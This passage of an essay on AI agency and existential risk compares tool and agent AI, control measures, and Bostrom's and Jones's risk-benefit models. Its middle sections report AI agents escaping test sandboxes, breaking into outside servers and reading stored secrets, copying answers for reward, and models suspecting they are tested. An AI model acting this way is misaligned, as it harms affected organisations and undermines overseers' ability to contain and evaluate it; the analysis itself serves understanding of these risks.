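| AI agent in 2026 | The user, though the agent adds smaller goals | Mostly the agent | Sometimes | Yes, once someone starts it |

Running without a user is weak evidence that a system is an agent. A thermostat runs without one, but it can only turn the heating on and off. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that it responds to the temperature without learning anything, since its rule may never change.

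Machines can also work against people without trying to. In 2018 and 2019, faulty sensors on two Boeing 737 MAX planes indicated that the nose was too high, and automatic flight-control software pushed it down again and again while the pilots struggled to raise it. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people in total. The software followed the same rule however the pilots responded. A machine that noticed their corrections and looked for a way around them would be an agent in a much stronger sense and would be much harder to stop.

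A guard dog has its own wants, which training only partly changes, and it may ignore its owner when it sees a rabbit. It is far more of an agent than a nuclear missile but far less dangerous, because agency threatens humanity only when it comes with enough power. The worry about superintelligence is that it would be as independent as a dog and far more capable than its owner.

A language model by itself produces text only when someone gives it an input. Developers turn it into an agent by adding software that carries out the steps the model selects and feeds back the results so the model can select the next one. The same model can therefore be close to a tool in one product and an agent in another. Sienicki and Sienicki recommend judging the whole system, including its permissions. An agent with read-only access to a database, for example, cannot change it directly. Even a model that only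 writes text can affect the world if people follow its advice.

Some skeptics doubt that AI is fundamentally unlike every earlier technology. Long before language models, engineers had built machines that planned, learned from feedback or copied software. These skeptics think the change is that one system can now combine these abilities and apply them to many kinds of work.

It is often hard to say who sets an AI agent's goals. If a user asks for a website and the agent works out that it needs a password to finish, getting the password becomes a goal that the user never mentioned. Training may also give an AI goals that its developers never intended.

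### The case that people can keep control

Narayanan and Kapoor think that AI is a tool and that people can keep it that way without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, they call AI a "normal" technology. They do not mean that its effects will be small, since they also call electricity and the internet normal.

Narayanan and Kapoor describe the feared sequence as one in which machines become more capable, then gain more power, and people lose control of them. They accept that capabilities will probably keep rising indefinitely. Writers who worry about superintelligence often assume that very capable machines will gain power, and so try to give them good goals. Narayanan and Kapoor would instead withhold power from capable machines.

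Narayanan and Kapoor define power as the ability to change one's surroundings. People today have roughly the same bodies and brains as their distant ancestors, yet they can alter the climate because they have better tools and knowledge. Narayanan and Kapoor see AI as another addition to human power. They argue that there is no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than people who have AI to help them.

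Chess is a difficult case for this argument, because a person working with a chess computer can hardly do better than play the computer's moves. Narayanan and Kapoor think that this is because chess rewards speed, and that few important tasks resemble it. When people are too slow for part of a task, such as running a nuclear reactor, engineers automate that part and leave people in charge of the rest.

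Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting political events or at persuading others to act against their own interests. The second prediction is especially important because people could not easily withhold power from a machine that could talk anybody into anything. In an experiment by Francesco Salvi and colleagues, published in 2025, GPT-4 was usually more persuasive than human opponents in online debates when it had personal information about the people it was debating. But those people lost nothing by changing their opinions. Narayanan and Kapoor make the same criticism of a test in which people could lose at most a £20 bonus, which they could give to charity. Neither result shows whether a machine could persuade an engineer to sabotage a power station.

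Narayanan and Kapoor also think that discussions of control focus too much on two extremes, relying on the machine's own good values or having a person approve every action. Under the second, either the person starts approving actions without checking them or the company loses customers to a less careful rival. Many other methods lie between these extremes. Auditors can examine a system before its release, and monitors can alert staff when it behaves unexpectedly. Developers can limit its access to what the task requires, make its actions reversible, or have simpler and more reliable AI systems monitor it. They can also add circuit breakers that stop it automatically, like the ones regulators introduced in financial markets after a sudden crash in 2010.

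Companies have reason to use such methods, because unreliable machines are bad for business. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of self-driving cars, where Waymo, which reportedly had a strong safety culture, did better than its rivals. Uber had to sell its self-driving unit, which was notoriously lax about safety, and Cruise fell behind after it lost its licence. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that social media went differently, partly because a social harm is much harder to trace to a particular product than a crash is to a car. The market therefore protects better against visible failures than against a machine that hides what it is doing. Their analysis also leaves out military AI, though armies have some of the strongest reasons to let machines act quickly.

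### What "speculative" means

Narayanan and Kapoor, who see AI as a normal technology, answer Bostrom's paper-clip story by arguing that a machine would have to prove itself in minor tasks before anyone gave it control of something important. They imagine a robot sent to the shop to get paper clips "as quickly as possible." If it ignored traffic laws or tried to steal the paper clips, its owners would shut it down and have it redesigned, so a machine that took orders this literally would never be given control of the world's steel supply.

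A more capable machine might behave well in minor tasks and misbehave only after it gained power. Narayanan and Kapoor call such deception "a mere engineering problem," though an important one. Developers have an advantage over the machine because they can look inside it, and they can use other AI systems to detect lies. If they miss a deception, protections outside the AI system, such as secure power grids and financial controls, should still limit the damage.

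"AI as Normal Technology" calls catastrophic misalignment by far the most speculative of the risks it discusses. A speculative risk, in this sense, is one that may actually be zero, and further observation or research could settle whether it is. For example, in early 2025 astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2 percent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. Unless someone intervened, it was either going to hit or miss, and further measurements resolved the uncertainty. A 10 percent chance of nuclear war in the next decade is different, because it depends on events and decisions that nobody can observe yet.

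On this definition, a speculative risk can still be serious. A 2 percent chance of impact was a strong reason to keep measuring the asteroid's path. AI fits the definition only partly. Research might establish whether a particular training method produces deceptive machines, but whether some company will use that method anyway in ten years depends on future decisions, as nuclear war does.

The philosopher Selmer Bringsjord, replying to Joy, also argued that people should fear what some humans may do with robots rather than the robots themselves. He accepted that the future might be dark, but argued that Joy's reasoning about robots did not show this.

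The two dangers can occur together. In 2023 an anonymous developer gave an AI agent called ChaosGPT the goal of destroying humanity. The agent posted threats on Twitter and did no real damage. Anyone who shares Bringsjord's view could fairly blame the developer. But if a future agent could keep itself running, arresting the person who started it would not stop the agent.

### Tool AI and the demand for agents

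If agency is the problem, people could try to build powerful AI without it. Holden Karnofsky, who then ran the charity evaluator GiveWell, suggested this in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute* (2012), a critique of the organisation now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He argued that the institute had neglected the difference between tools and agents in its warnings.

In Karnofsky's account, an agent and a tool would both calculate which action best served some purpose. The agent would then carry out that action, whereas the tool would show the user the result and explain it. His example of a tool was Google Maps, which finds a route and displays it but leaves the driver to decide whether to follow it.

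The main objection is economic. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), the writer Gwern Branwen argued that agents would outcompete tools because agents don't have to wait for people. Suppose a task has 1,000 steps, a machine takes one second on each, and a person takes a minute to check each one. The machine alone would finish in about 17 minutes, but with the checks it would take about 17 hours. If the person checked only every hundredth step, the task would take about 27 minutes, but nobody would check the other 990 steps.

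Branwen also argued that agents would be more intelligent than tools, because a system that can choose its own experiments and what to look up will learn more than one that waits for people to supply data. OpenAI's growing use of agents suggests that AI research benefits from this kind of independence.

Narayanan and Kapoor accept part of the economic argument, since they too expect a system that needs approval for every action to lose to a less safe one. But they think errors and accidents will stop companies from handing over too much control, and they expect more and more human jobs to consist of supervising AI and specifying what it should do. That could well happen where mistakes appear quickly and are expensive for the company that makes them. It is less likely where a company gains immediately from removing supervision while the whole world shares the risk.

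Another objection is that a tool that makes plans is already partly an agent. Google Maps is safe partly because drivers can understand the routes it offers, all of which are fairly harmless. A plan to end an epidemic might have thousands of steps, including some whose purpose no person understood. The user would still set the goal and give the order to begin, but the machine would have chosen every step. If people routinely followed such plans, keeping the machine disconnected from everything else would do little to protect them.

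Tool AI still has safety advantages. A program that can only display its answers cannot copy itself to another computer, and people have time to notice a bad plan before they finish carrying it out. Narrow tools are even safer. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, has been very useful to biologists though it cannot act on its predictions. But a developer who offers only tools cannot stop a customer from adding the software that turns a general model into an agent.

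### Whether good behaviour in tests carries over

Requiring machines to do well in minor tasks first protects people only if behaviour in those tasks predicts behaviour in major ones. Narayanan and Kapoor's own essay describes a test that failed to predict later performance. The software company Epic made a tool to warn hospitals about sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed very accurate in the company's tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases. Its inputs included whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which is often a sign that the doctor has recognised the infection.

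Hospitals could discover this error because the tool kept making it. A deceptive machine waiting for power would give no such warning, so its success in minor tasks would not show that it was safe in major ones. Developers would need other evidence, such as an understanding of the machine's internal workings or tests it could not distinguish from real life.

The argument also assumes that a failed test does no harm outside the test. In 2026 that assumption proved false several times.

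### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI (2026) disclosed in July that its models had left an isolated test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had been measuring the models' ability to attack software, and had reduced their refusals and left other safeguards off for this test. The models inferred that Hugging Face might hold answers to the test, and took them. OpenAI described the models as "hyperfocused" on a narrow testing goal.

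Its later technical report described more of the damage. According to Axios's *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private collections of code. They also broke into OpenAI's internal systems, where they could read 956 stored secrets.

The incident is strong evidence that current AI agents can choose means nobody gave them and get past barriers people put in their way, but it is no evidence that they set their own ultimate goals, because everything they did served the test. Getting past a barrier is also a weaker form of resistance than fighting being switched off. But an agent can be dangerous without a goal of its own, since a restriction can be an obstacle to almost any task.

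The incident shows much less about extinction. The models were not trying to hurt anyone, controlled no weapons, and depended on people to keep their computers running. Hugging Face's staff detected and stopped the intrusion with the help of their own AI agents. Booth (2026), in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*, reports that the immediate consequences were limited, though they could have been much worse in a hospital or a power grid.

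Experts disagreed about what went wrong. Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer who once worked for OpenAI as a contractor, told Booth that such test environments are notoriously insecure, and that this one was not truly sealed because it had a connection for downloading software. Nuclear plants, by contrast, often physically disconnect critical systems from the internet. Marius Hobbhahn, whose company Apollo Research tests AI models for deception, asked what people should expect from much more powerful models if they could not contain this one. Both can be right, since ordinary precautions might have stopped these models but might not stop a more capable one.

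The incident supports some of what Narayanan and Kapoor expect. OpenAI deactivated the internal research model that did most of the damage, tightened its controls, and delayed the release of another model, Astra. That is roughly the shutdown and redesign they predicted for their shoplifting robot. But OpenAI had missed earlier chances to act. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity, and the staff on duty decided not to stop the test. About a month earlier, Axios reports, an internal team had seen agents using the internet without permission.

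OpenAI also found that its training may have encouraged this behaviour. In one training run, agents increasingly learned to exploit their surroundings when the tools they were supposed to use were missing or broken, and some received rewards for it. One agent was supposed to recreate a program, but it gained access to the original, copied the answer and got full credit. The developers had taught a machine something they did not want it to learn, but they could find the cause and try to correct it.

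### Machines that mistook reality for a test

Other companies' disclosures were less alarming. After OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic began reviewing its own security tests. It checked 141,006 test runs and found that its models had entered the real systems of three organisations (Hamit, 2026, *Meta AI model hacks outside company during security test*). Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected, and they treated real companies as part of the exercise. It found no evidence that the models had pursued goals of their own or deliberately tried to escape. It later found a fourth case, from January 2026, that its first search had missed.

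Griffin and Metz report in *Meta AI model accessed internet, hacked outside firm during testing* that Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 entered an outside service after a similar error by the same testing company. In a separate OpenAI test, a model attacked a real website because the site had the same name as a fictional target.

These cases provide little evidence about whether AI acts for itself, because the models were attacking what people had told them to attack, or thought they were. They show more clearly why access matters, since a harmless exercise became a real intrusion because of how people had connected the machine. None of the intrusions came close to threatening human survival.

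A configuration error cannot explain every case. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access, and the model took a series of unauthorised actions online. Anthropic had already disclosed in April that an internal Mythos system gained access it was not supposed to have. Booth writes that the company found out when one of its researchers, having lunch in a park, received an email from the model. That case is troubling mainly because Anthropic learned of it from the model rather than from its own monitoring.

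### Safer behaviour and suspicion of tests

Anthropic has since measured how often its models cross such boundaries. It ran more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened test environment, and most of the tasks could be solved only by escaping it. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) gives the share of scenarios in which each model used passwords or files from outside the environment:

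| Model | Share of scenarios |
|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 39% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 21% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 5.1% |
| Opus 5.5 | 3.3% |
| Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% |

The fall from 39 to 3.1 percent suggests that developers can greatly reduce this behaviour even as models become more capable. In most scenarios, a model could respect the boundary only by leaving its task unfinished, and Mythos 5.2 usually did so. This is good evidence that more capable agents need not be more ruthless.

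However, Mythos 5.2 and its sister model Fable 5.2 also said more often than any other recent Claude model that they suspected they were being tested. Anthropic says this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. In an invented example, a model crosses the boundary in 39 percent of scenarios it believes are real, and never when it suspects a test. If it suspected a test in 92 percent of scenarios, its measured rate would be 3.1 percent, even though it was no safer in real use. This example is extreme, and better training could instead explain the whole improvement. The rates alone are not enough to tell which explanation is correct.

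If AI models can tell when people are testing them, one of the main ways of finding out whether they would try to take over the world becomes less reliable. Recognising a test does not necessarily mean that a model is planning to deceive anyone, because many tests are unrealistic and a capable model can notice this without any such plan. Using a stray password to finish a task also does not show that a model would try to take over the world.

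Anthropic therefore also relies on outside testers, studies of the models' internal workings, and records of how its staff use the models. It judged that Mythos 5.2 posed a low risk of unsafe behaviour in high-stakes situations. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Zvi Mowshowitz tentatively agreed about misalignment but disputed the company's judgement of how much the model speeds up AI research.

Records of real use avoid some of the problems of artificial tests. When Anthropic monitored Mythos 5.1, it found troubling actions in fewer than 0.01 percent of the model's responses, and these actions served the user's task rather than a goal of the model's own. The company found no overtly malicious actions and no long-term strategic deception. This counts against the idea that today's models are secretly working towards a takeover, although monitoring can miss behaviour that a model hides well. A rate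 just below 0.01 percent would still mean almost 100 such actions per million responses, so the safety of widely used agents depends heavily on how much damage a single action can do.

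## How large benefits weigh against a chance of extinction

People accept a small chance of death when they drive to work or have an operation under anaesthetic, because they think the benefits are worth it. If a superintelligence could cure most diseases and make everyone rich, people might reasonably accept some chance that it would kill them all. How large a chance they could reasonably accept depends on how much they value longer and richer lives, whose lives they count, and whether waiting would reduce the risk.

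### Why delay also costs lives

The case for building superintelligence despite the risk starts from the fact that everyone alive today will die anyway if nothing changes. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares building it to surgery for severe heart disease, and rejects the common comparison to Russian roulette. The patient might die during surgery, but without it faces a small daily risk of death that adds up over time.

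About 62 million people die every year, most of them from ageing and disease. Bostrom thinks superintelligence could speed up medicine enough to cure all diseases and restore old people to youthful health, for instance by regrowing the neurons that Alzheimer's disease destroys. If he is right, tens of millions more people will die for each year that superintelligence is delayed.

Superintelligence might also protect humanity from other dangers by helping to prevent wars, counter engineered diseases and deflect asteroids. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) separates "state risks", which accumulate while humanity stays vulnerable, from "step risks", which come from a single event such as the creation of the first superintelligence. Delaying superintelligence gives researchers time to reduce the step risk, but the state risks keep accumulating in the meantime.

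Suppose, with invented numbers, that other dangers have a 0.1 percent chance of ending humanity each year, that a safe superintelligence would remove them, and that launching a superintelligence today carries a 10 percent chance of extinction. If ten years of research would cut the launch risk to 5 percent, waiting lowers the total risk to about 6 percent. If the research would cut the launch risk only to 9.5 percent, waiting raises the total to 10.4 percent.

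Asteroids add very little to this argument, because humanity has survived natural dangers for hundreds of thousands of years. Engineered diseases add more, but AI may help people make them, so a superintelligence would partly be protecting humanity from a danger that earlier AI had increased. Bostrom himself expects that if death rates change sharply as machines approach human ability, they are more likely to rise than fall. He takes this as a reason to keep any delay at that stage short.

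### Bostrom's two calculations

In 2003 Bostrom had come to a very different conclusion about delay. His article *Astronomical Waste* estimated that each second of delay in settling the surrounding cluster of galaxies loses at least 100 trillion potential lives. Galaxies last for billions of years, however, so a delay of a few decades loses only a tiny fraction of the possible future, while extinction loses all of it. One percent of a billion years is 10 million years, so Bostrom concluded that lowering the chance of existential catastrophe by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years.

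The 2003 calculation counts everyone who might ever live. The 2026 paper takes what philosophers call a person-affecting view and counts only people who already exist. If the benefits were delayed, many of these people would die before receiving any. About 0.8 percent of the world's 8 billion people die each year. If superintelligence would save them, a one-percentage-point cut in extinction risk would justify a delay of at most about 15 months for people alive today.

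The two papers are consistent. *Astronomical Waste* already noted that someone who cares only about existing people has a reason to hurry. In a note above the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom warns that deciding which timing is best overall would require considering other important factors.

### How long existing people should wait

Bostrom's simplest calculation compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. He assumes that people have 40 years left on average. If the launch succeeds, medicine gives everyone the yearly risk of death of a healthy 20-year-old for good, which makes life expectancy about 1,400 years. If p is the chance that the launch kills everyone, it raises average life expectancy when

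(1 − p) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any p below 97 percent.

The limit is much lower under other assumptions. If success added only 20 years to people's lives, it would be 33 percent. For someone who discounts future years by 3 percent a year, it would be about 44 percent, because years centuries away then count for almost nothing. Bostrom also points out that few people would accept a coin toss that would either double their remaining years or kill them at once, so most people do not value 1,400 years 35 times as much as 40.

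In practice people could also launch later, once research had made the machine safer. Rearranging Bostrom's formula for the best launch date shows that waiting is worthwhile as long as the risk is above

(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

Here m₀ is the yearly death rate before the launch, m₁ is the rate after a successful launch, and r is how fast research reduces the risk. The table gives some of the waiting times Bostrom calculates without discounting.

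| Research cuts the risk each year by | Starting risk 5% | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 50% | Starting risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None | None | 14.3 years |
| 10% | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Very fast research makes long waits unnecessary, and very slow research makes most of them pointless. The longest waits come in between.

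These short waits leave a lot of danger. If research cuts the risk by 10 percent a year, the formula favours launching once the chance of killing everyone has fallen to about 19 percent. The figure is so high partly because Bostrom sets the yearly death rate at 2.5 percent, which matches a life expectancy of 40 years if the risk of death never changes. The real rate is about 0.8 percent, because most people alive are still fairly young and will face most of their risk of death when they are older. At that rate, the formula favours waiting until the chance of killing everyone has fallen to about 6 percent.

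Bostrom's more detailed models divide the wait into the periods before and after a superintelligence exists. Until it exists, safety researchers can study only weaker systems. Afterward they can study the superintelligence itself and use its abilities in their own work, so he expects safety to improve fastest in the first weeks and months of the second period. He advises "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers should build the capability quickly, then pause for months or a few years before using it widely.

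This advice works only if people can contain the machine during the pause. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face while they were being tested, so a pause before release would not have prevented it. A more capable machine might do its worst damage during the stage when Bostrom wants people to study it.

### How much risk greater wealth could justify

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the Stanford economist Jones (2023) asks how much risk of extinction people should accept in return for becoming much richer. Jones values a year of life in the United States at about $250,000, roughly six times annual consumption per person, which is about $40,000.

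A single gamble shows why the answer varies so much. If the gamble succeeds, everyone's consumption rises tenfold for good, and if it fails, everyone dies. Economists use a utility function to describe how good life is at each level of consumption. Let x be consumption relative to today, and give death a utility of zero. Two functions that fit Jones's figure are

- logarithmic utility: 6 + ln x
- bounded utility: 7 − 1/x

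Both functions equal 6 today, when x is 1, and a 1 percent rise in today's consumption adds about 0.01 to each. A person's choices about small risks and small sums of money would therefore not reveal which function describes them better.

The gamble is worth taking if the chance of survival multiplied by the new utility is more than the current utility of 6. A tenfold rise in consumption raises logarithmic utility to about 8.3, so the largest acceptable risk of extinction is 1 − 6/8.3, or about 28 percent. Bounded utility rises only to 6.9, which reduces the largest acceptable risk to 1 − 6/6.9, or about 13 percent.

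| Consumption rises to | Acceptable risk with logarithmic utility | Acceptable risk with bounded utility |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times today's | 10.4% | 7.7% |
| 10 times | 27.7% | 13.0% |
| 100 times | 43.4% | 14.2% |
| 1,000 times | 53.5% | 14.3% |
| No limit | Approaches 100% | Approaches 14.3% |

With logarithmic utility, every tenfold rise in wealth adds 2.3 to utility, however rich people already are, so enough wealth can outweigh any risk of extinction short of certainty. With bounded utility, the first doubling of wealth adds 0.5, and all further increases together add only another 0.5, so utility can rise from 6 today to at most 7. Even unlimited wealth would therefore improve life by only a sixth, which justifies at most about a 14 percent chance of extinction.

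Jones finds it unappealing that logarithmic utility would justify almost any risk for the sake of infinite consumption. Many economists prefer utility functions in which extra consumption loses its value faster. Under these functions, a person who already consumes a great deal gains little from consuming more, but would still lose the rest of their life in an extinction.

### Jones's two models

In the first of Jones's models, people choose how long to run an AI that raises consumption by 10 percent a year but has a 1 percent chance each year of killing everyone. He made up these risks for illustration, and for simplicity he treats all the growth and danger as arriving at once. Another year of AI adds 10 percent to consumption, at the cost of a 1 percent chance of losing lives worth v times consumption. People should stop when the gain and the cost are equal:

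v = g/δ = 10% / 1% = 10

Here g is the growth rate and δ is the yearly risk. The value of a year of life, v, starts at six and rises as people get richer. How soon v reaches ten depends on γ, which measures how fast extra consumption loses its value. Logarithmic utility corresponds to γ = 1 and the bounded function above to γ = 2.

| γ | Years of running the AI | Final consumption | Total chance of extinction |
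|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 times today's | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 times | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 times | 2% |

If the yearly risk is 2 percent instead of 1, g/δ is only five. A year of life is already worth six, so people should never start the AI, for any value of γ in the table. At a yearly risk of 1 percent, the best policy with logarithmic utility is to run the AI for 40 years.

Jones's second model replaces the yearly risk with a single risk when people adopt AI. Without AI, consumption grows by 2 percent a year and 1 percent of people die each year, so life expectancy is 100 years. With AI, either consumption grows by 10 percent a year or a singularity makes it infinite at once. In some versions AI also halves the death rate, which doubles life expectancy to 200 years. The table shows the largest risk worth accepting.

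| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth and longer lives | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption and longer lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

For γ = 2, even infinite consumption justifies a risk of only 7.1 percent, about half the limit in the single gamble. The gain is smaller here because people would have become richer without AI too.

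Longer lives matter much more than faster growth because their value does not shrink as people get richer. Jones describes lower mortality and extinction risk as measured "in the same units", since both change how long people can expect to live. If AI halved the death rate but added nothing to growth, his formula would still put the limit on acceptable risk at about 26 percent for γ = 2. Nearly all of the 29 percent therefore comes from longer lives, so the case for accepting a large risk depends much more on medicine than on wealth.

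### Why future generations can weigh on either side

Counting future people seems to favor caution, because extinction would prevent all of their lives. Jones's model supports this when AI brings only wealth. Lowering the discount rate, which gives the future more weight, reduces the acceptable risk for a singularity with γ = 2 from 7.1 to 3.1 percent. With no discounting, the acceptable risk would fall to zero.

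Faster growth can strengthen this reason for caution, since there is then a richer future to lose. *The Economics of p(doom)* calculates how much consumption a planner who cares about everyone's welfare would give up to remove a risk of extinction, and finds that the amount is larger when AI makes growth faster. Even for a long-run risk that seems almost negligible, the planner would give up a substantial share of consumption, especially if they discounted the future little.

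However, future people would benefit from longer lives too. When Jones combines the lower discount rate with a halved death rate, the acceptable risk rises from 30.4 to 91.2 percent. The birth rate stays the same in this version, so lower mortality also makes the population grow faster forever, and the future becomes about eleven times as valuable. The argument also works without faster population growth. If the same number of people are born each year and AI doubles how long they live, someone who adds up everyone's welfare without discounting would accept up to a 50 percent chance of extinction.

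The large figures assume that the choice is between AI now and no AI ever. If people could get the same cures fifty years later at a much lower risk, nearly all future generations would still have them. The interests of future generations would then be a strong reason to wait, as *Astronomical Waste* argues. Those interests would favor going ahead if refusing now meant losing the benefits for good, or if some other disaster would probably end humanity during the delay.

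### People who did not agree to the gamble

If a superintelligence could kill everyone, the people who decided to launch it would be risking billions of lives besides their own. Nobody could opt out of that risk the way a heart patient can refuse surgery, and future people could not even be asked.

The people affected would probably disagree about how much risk to accept. Bostrom's model implies that the old, the sick and the poor should want an earlier launch than people who are young and comfortable, because they have less to lose or less time to wait. Jones likewise expects people with low consumption to accept more risk for growth. Both describe people's interests, which may differ from what people want. For example, the mathematician Olle Häggström mentions in *full speed ahead* that he is 58, yet he calls the acceleration that he thinks Bostrom favours "abhorrent" in present circumstances.

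Late in 2025, tens of thousands of people signed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific agreement that it will be safe. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) sets out how countries could put such a ban into practice, and acknowledges that the ban would mean giving up useful AI capabilities, perhaps for decades.

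Supporters of a launch can answer that a ban also affects people who never agreed to it, such as a dying patient who would gladly take the risk. It does, but the ban denies the patient a possible cure, while the launch exposes people to a new danger created by someone else. Many people think it is worse to cause a death than to fail to prevent one. Those who think the two are equally bad will find the patient's complaint as strong as anyone else's.

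The calculations so far also assume that everyone would share the benefits. Suppose that in the gamble for ten times today's consumption, only one person in ten became richer, while everyone faced the risk of extinction. With bounded utility, average utility would rise from 6 to 6.09, and the largest acceptable risk would fall from 13 percent to about 1.5 percent.

Decision-makers might accept a higher risk than that, especially if they expected to be among the winners. In *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (2021), Binder was surprised how easily risks of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and worried that it would be rational for selfish people to take even larger ones. He concluded that spreading safety techniques might not always reduce the danger. For example, a company might refuse to launch its machine at a 60 percent risk, but launch it once a new technique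 cut the risk to 40 percent.

### What waiting could teach

Jones acknowledges that he leaves out the possibility of delaying AI until research has made it safer. Houlden added pauses to Jones's model in *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'* (2024). In 2025 he reported that a coding error had distorted his results, and that the corrected results favoured pausing in some cases.

Waiting can help even if it makes the machine no safer, because people may learn how dangerous it is. Suppose that in the gamble on a tenfold rise in consumption, the true risk of extinction is equally likely to be 1 percent or 25 percent. The average is 13 percent, so someone with bounded utility would be almost indifferent between taking the gamble and refusing it. If tests could reveal the true risk first, people would go ahead only if it was 1 percent. The overall chance of extinction would fall from 13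 percent to 0.5 percent, and they would still have almost an even chance of becoming ten times as rich. The value of waiting therefore depends on how much people could learn, which the average risk does not show.

Tests are rarely that good. Bostrom's model includes imperfect ones, which can identify an obviously terrible system but cannot reliably tell a 10 percent risk from a 20 percent one. Even these improve the expected result, because people can launch early when a system passes and wait when it keeps failing. But people must be willing to act on a failure, and a pass would be less informative if the machine could recognise that it was being tested.

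People can also learn by using a technology. *Technology Speed Limits* (2026) models both kinds of learning and argues that restraint now preserves the option of stopping later if going further proves too dangerous. It also suggests that the 2023 call to pause large AI experiments was premature, because more powerful systems had not done significant harm and had taught people a great deal. That judgement dates from June 2026, a month before OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face.

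How much a delay would improve safety is very uncertain. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models an AI company that divides its computing power among customers, more capable models and safety research. In one scenario, full-speed development has a 75 percent chance of ending in a permanent loss of human control, a figure taken from an example by the AI Futures Project. If the company first puts all its computing power into safety research and then develops its models up to a year late, the risk falls to 8 percent. Customers get no service at first and lose 13 percent of the value of the company's services over five years.

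The 8 percent figure applies only if safety research is productive enough, and nobody has measured how productive it is. A year's delay that cut the risk from 75 to 8 percent would be well worth it, even to people who ignore future generations. But under Bostrom's assumptions about medicine, a year's delay that cut the risk only from 5 to 4.5 percent would do existing people more harm than good.

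Spending money can also reduce the danger. Jones (2025) notes in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* that the United States lost nearly 4 percent of its GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic as people cut back on economic activity to avoid a disease with a mortality rate of about 0.3 percent. US agencies value an average life at $10 million or more, so avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth at least $100,000 per person, which is more than a year's GDP per person. In most of the cases he examines, it is worth spending at least 1 percent of GDP a year to reduce AI risk, even without counting future generations. The exceptions are mainly cases where the risk is low and spending does little to reduce it.

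### Whether to calculate at all

All these calculations use expected value, which multiplies each outcome by its probability and adds up the results. One objection is that the inputs are too uncertain. Expert estimates of the danger vary enormously, and the dollar values placed on a life come from everyday choices about small risks. For example, a worker might accept an extra 1 in 1,000 chance of death for $10,000, which implies that a life is worth $10 million. The same worker would probably refuse $5 million for a 50% chance of death. Human extinction is even further removed from the small risks on which the $10 million figure is based.

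Expected value also ignores how deaths are distributed. Jones's calculation treats a 10 percent chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of 10 percent of people, because each person's chance of dying is the same. He notes that many people feel that extinction is worse, which would lower the acceptable risk. Bostrom's 97 percent limit has a similar problem, because average life expectancy would be the same if a launch were certain to kill 97 percent of people and gave the remaining 3 percent about 1,400 years each. Hardly anyone would think it fair for 7.8 billion people to die so that around 240 million could live that long.

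The usual reply is that choosing any policy involves weighing the benefits against the chance of extinction, even if nobody writes down the numbers. Suppose a government delays superintelligence for ten years and expects this to lower the chance of extinction by one percentage point. If superintelligence would have prevented all deaths in that time, the delay results in 620 million deaths and saves 80 million existing people on average. The government may still be right to delay, because it may also give weight to future generations or to people's right not to have the gamble imposed on them, but it is then judging that those considerations outweigh a net loss of 540 million lives.

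This reply shows that nobody can avoid the trade-off, but not that the policy with the highest expected value is right. A person can consistently hold that no company may risk everyone's life without their agreement, however good the odds, just as a surgeon may not operate on an unwilling patient who would probably benefit. Someone who holds this view still has to decide whose agreement would be enough, since 8 billion people will never be unanimous.

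## Whether dangerous technology can be held back without losing the rest

If only a few technologies could end humanity, people might be able to hold back those few and keep the rest. A ban on one kind of machine, for example, need not stop anyone from developing cancer drugs. But this works only if people can tell dangerous research from useful research, and if nearly everyone able to do the dangerous kind chooses not to.

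### Giving up some kinds of research

Joy, who feared machines and germs that copy themselves, proposed "relinquishment", which meant that people would stop developing the most dangerous technologies by "limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge". He expected defences to create dangers of their own. He quoted the writer Arthur C. Clarke, who suspected that a complete missile defence might be possible in a century or so, but that the research would also produce far worse weapons.

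Joy's main lesson, drawn from the atomic bomb, was that a race is very hard to stop once it has begun. American physicists started work on the bomb because they feared that Hitler might get one first. They carried on after Germany surrendered, and Joy suspected that this was mainly because the project had gained momentum. In 1946 the United States proposed international control of atomic energy, but the United Nations never adopted the plan, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

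He admitted that his ban would be harder to enforce than limits on nuclear weapons. Nuclear tests are easy to detect, but the commercial and military uses of the new technologies overlap, so inspectors would have to look inside ordinary businesses, which would sacrifice some privacy and trade secrets.

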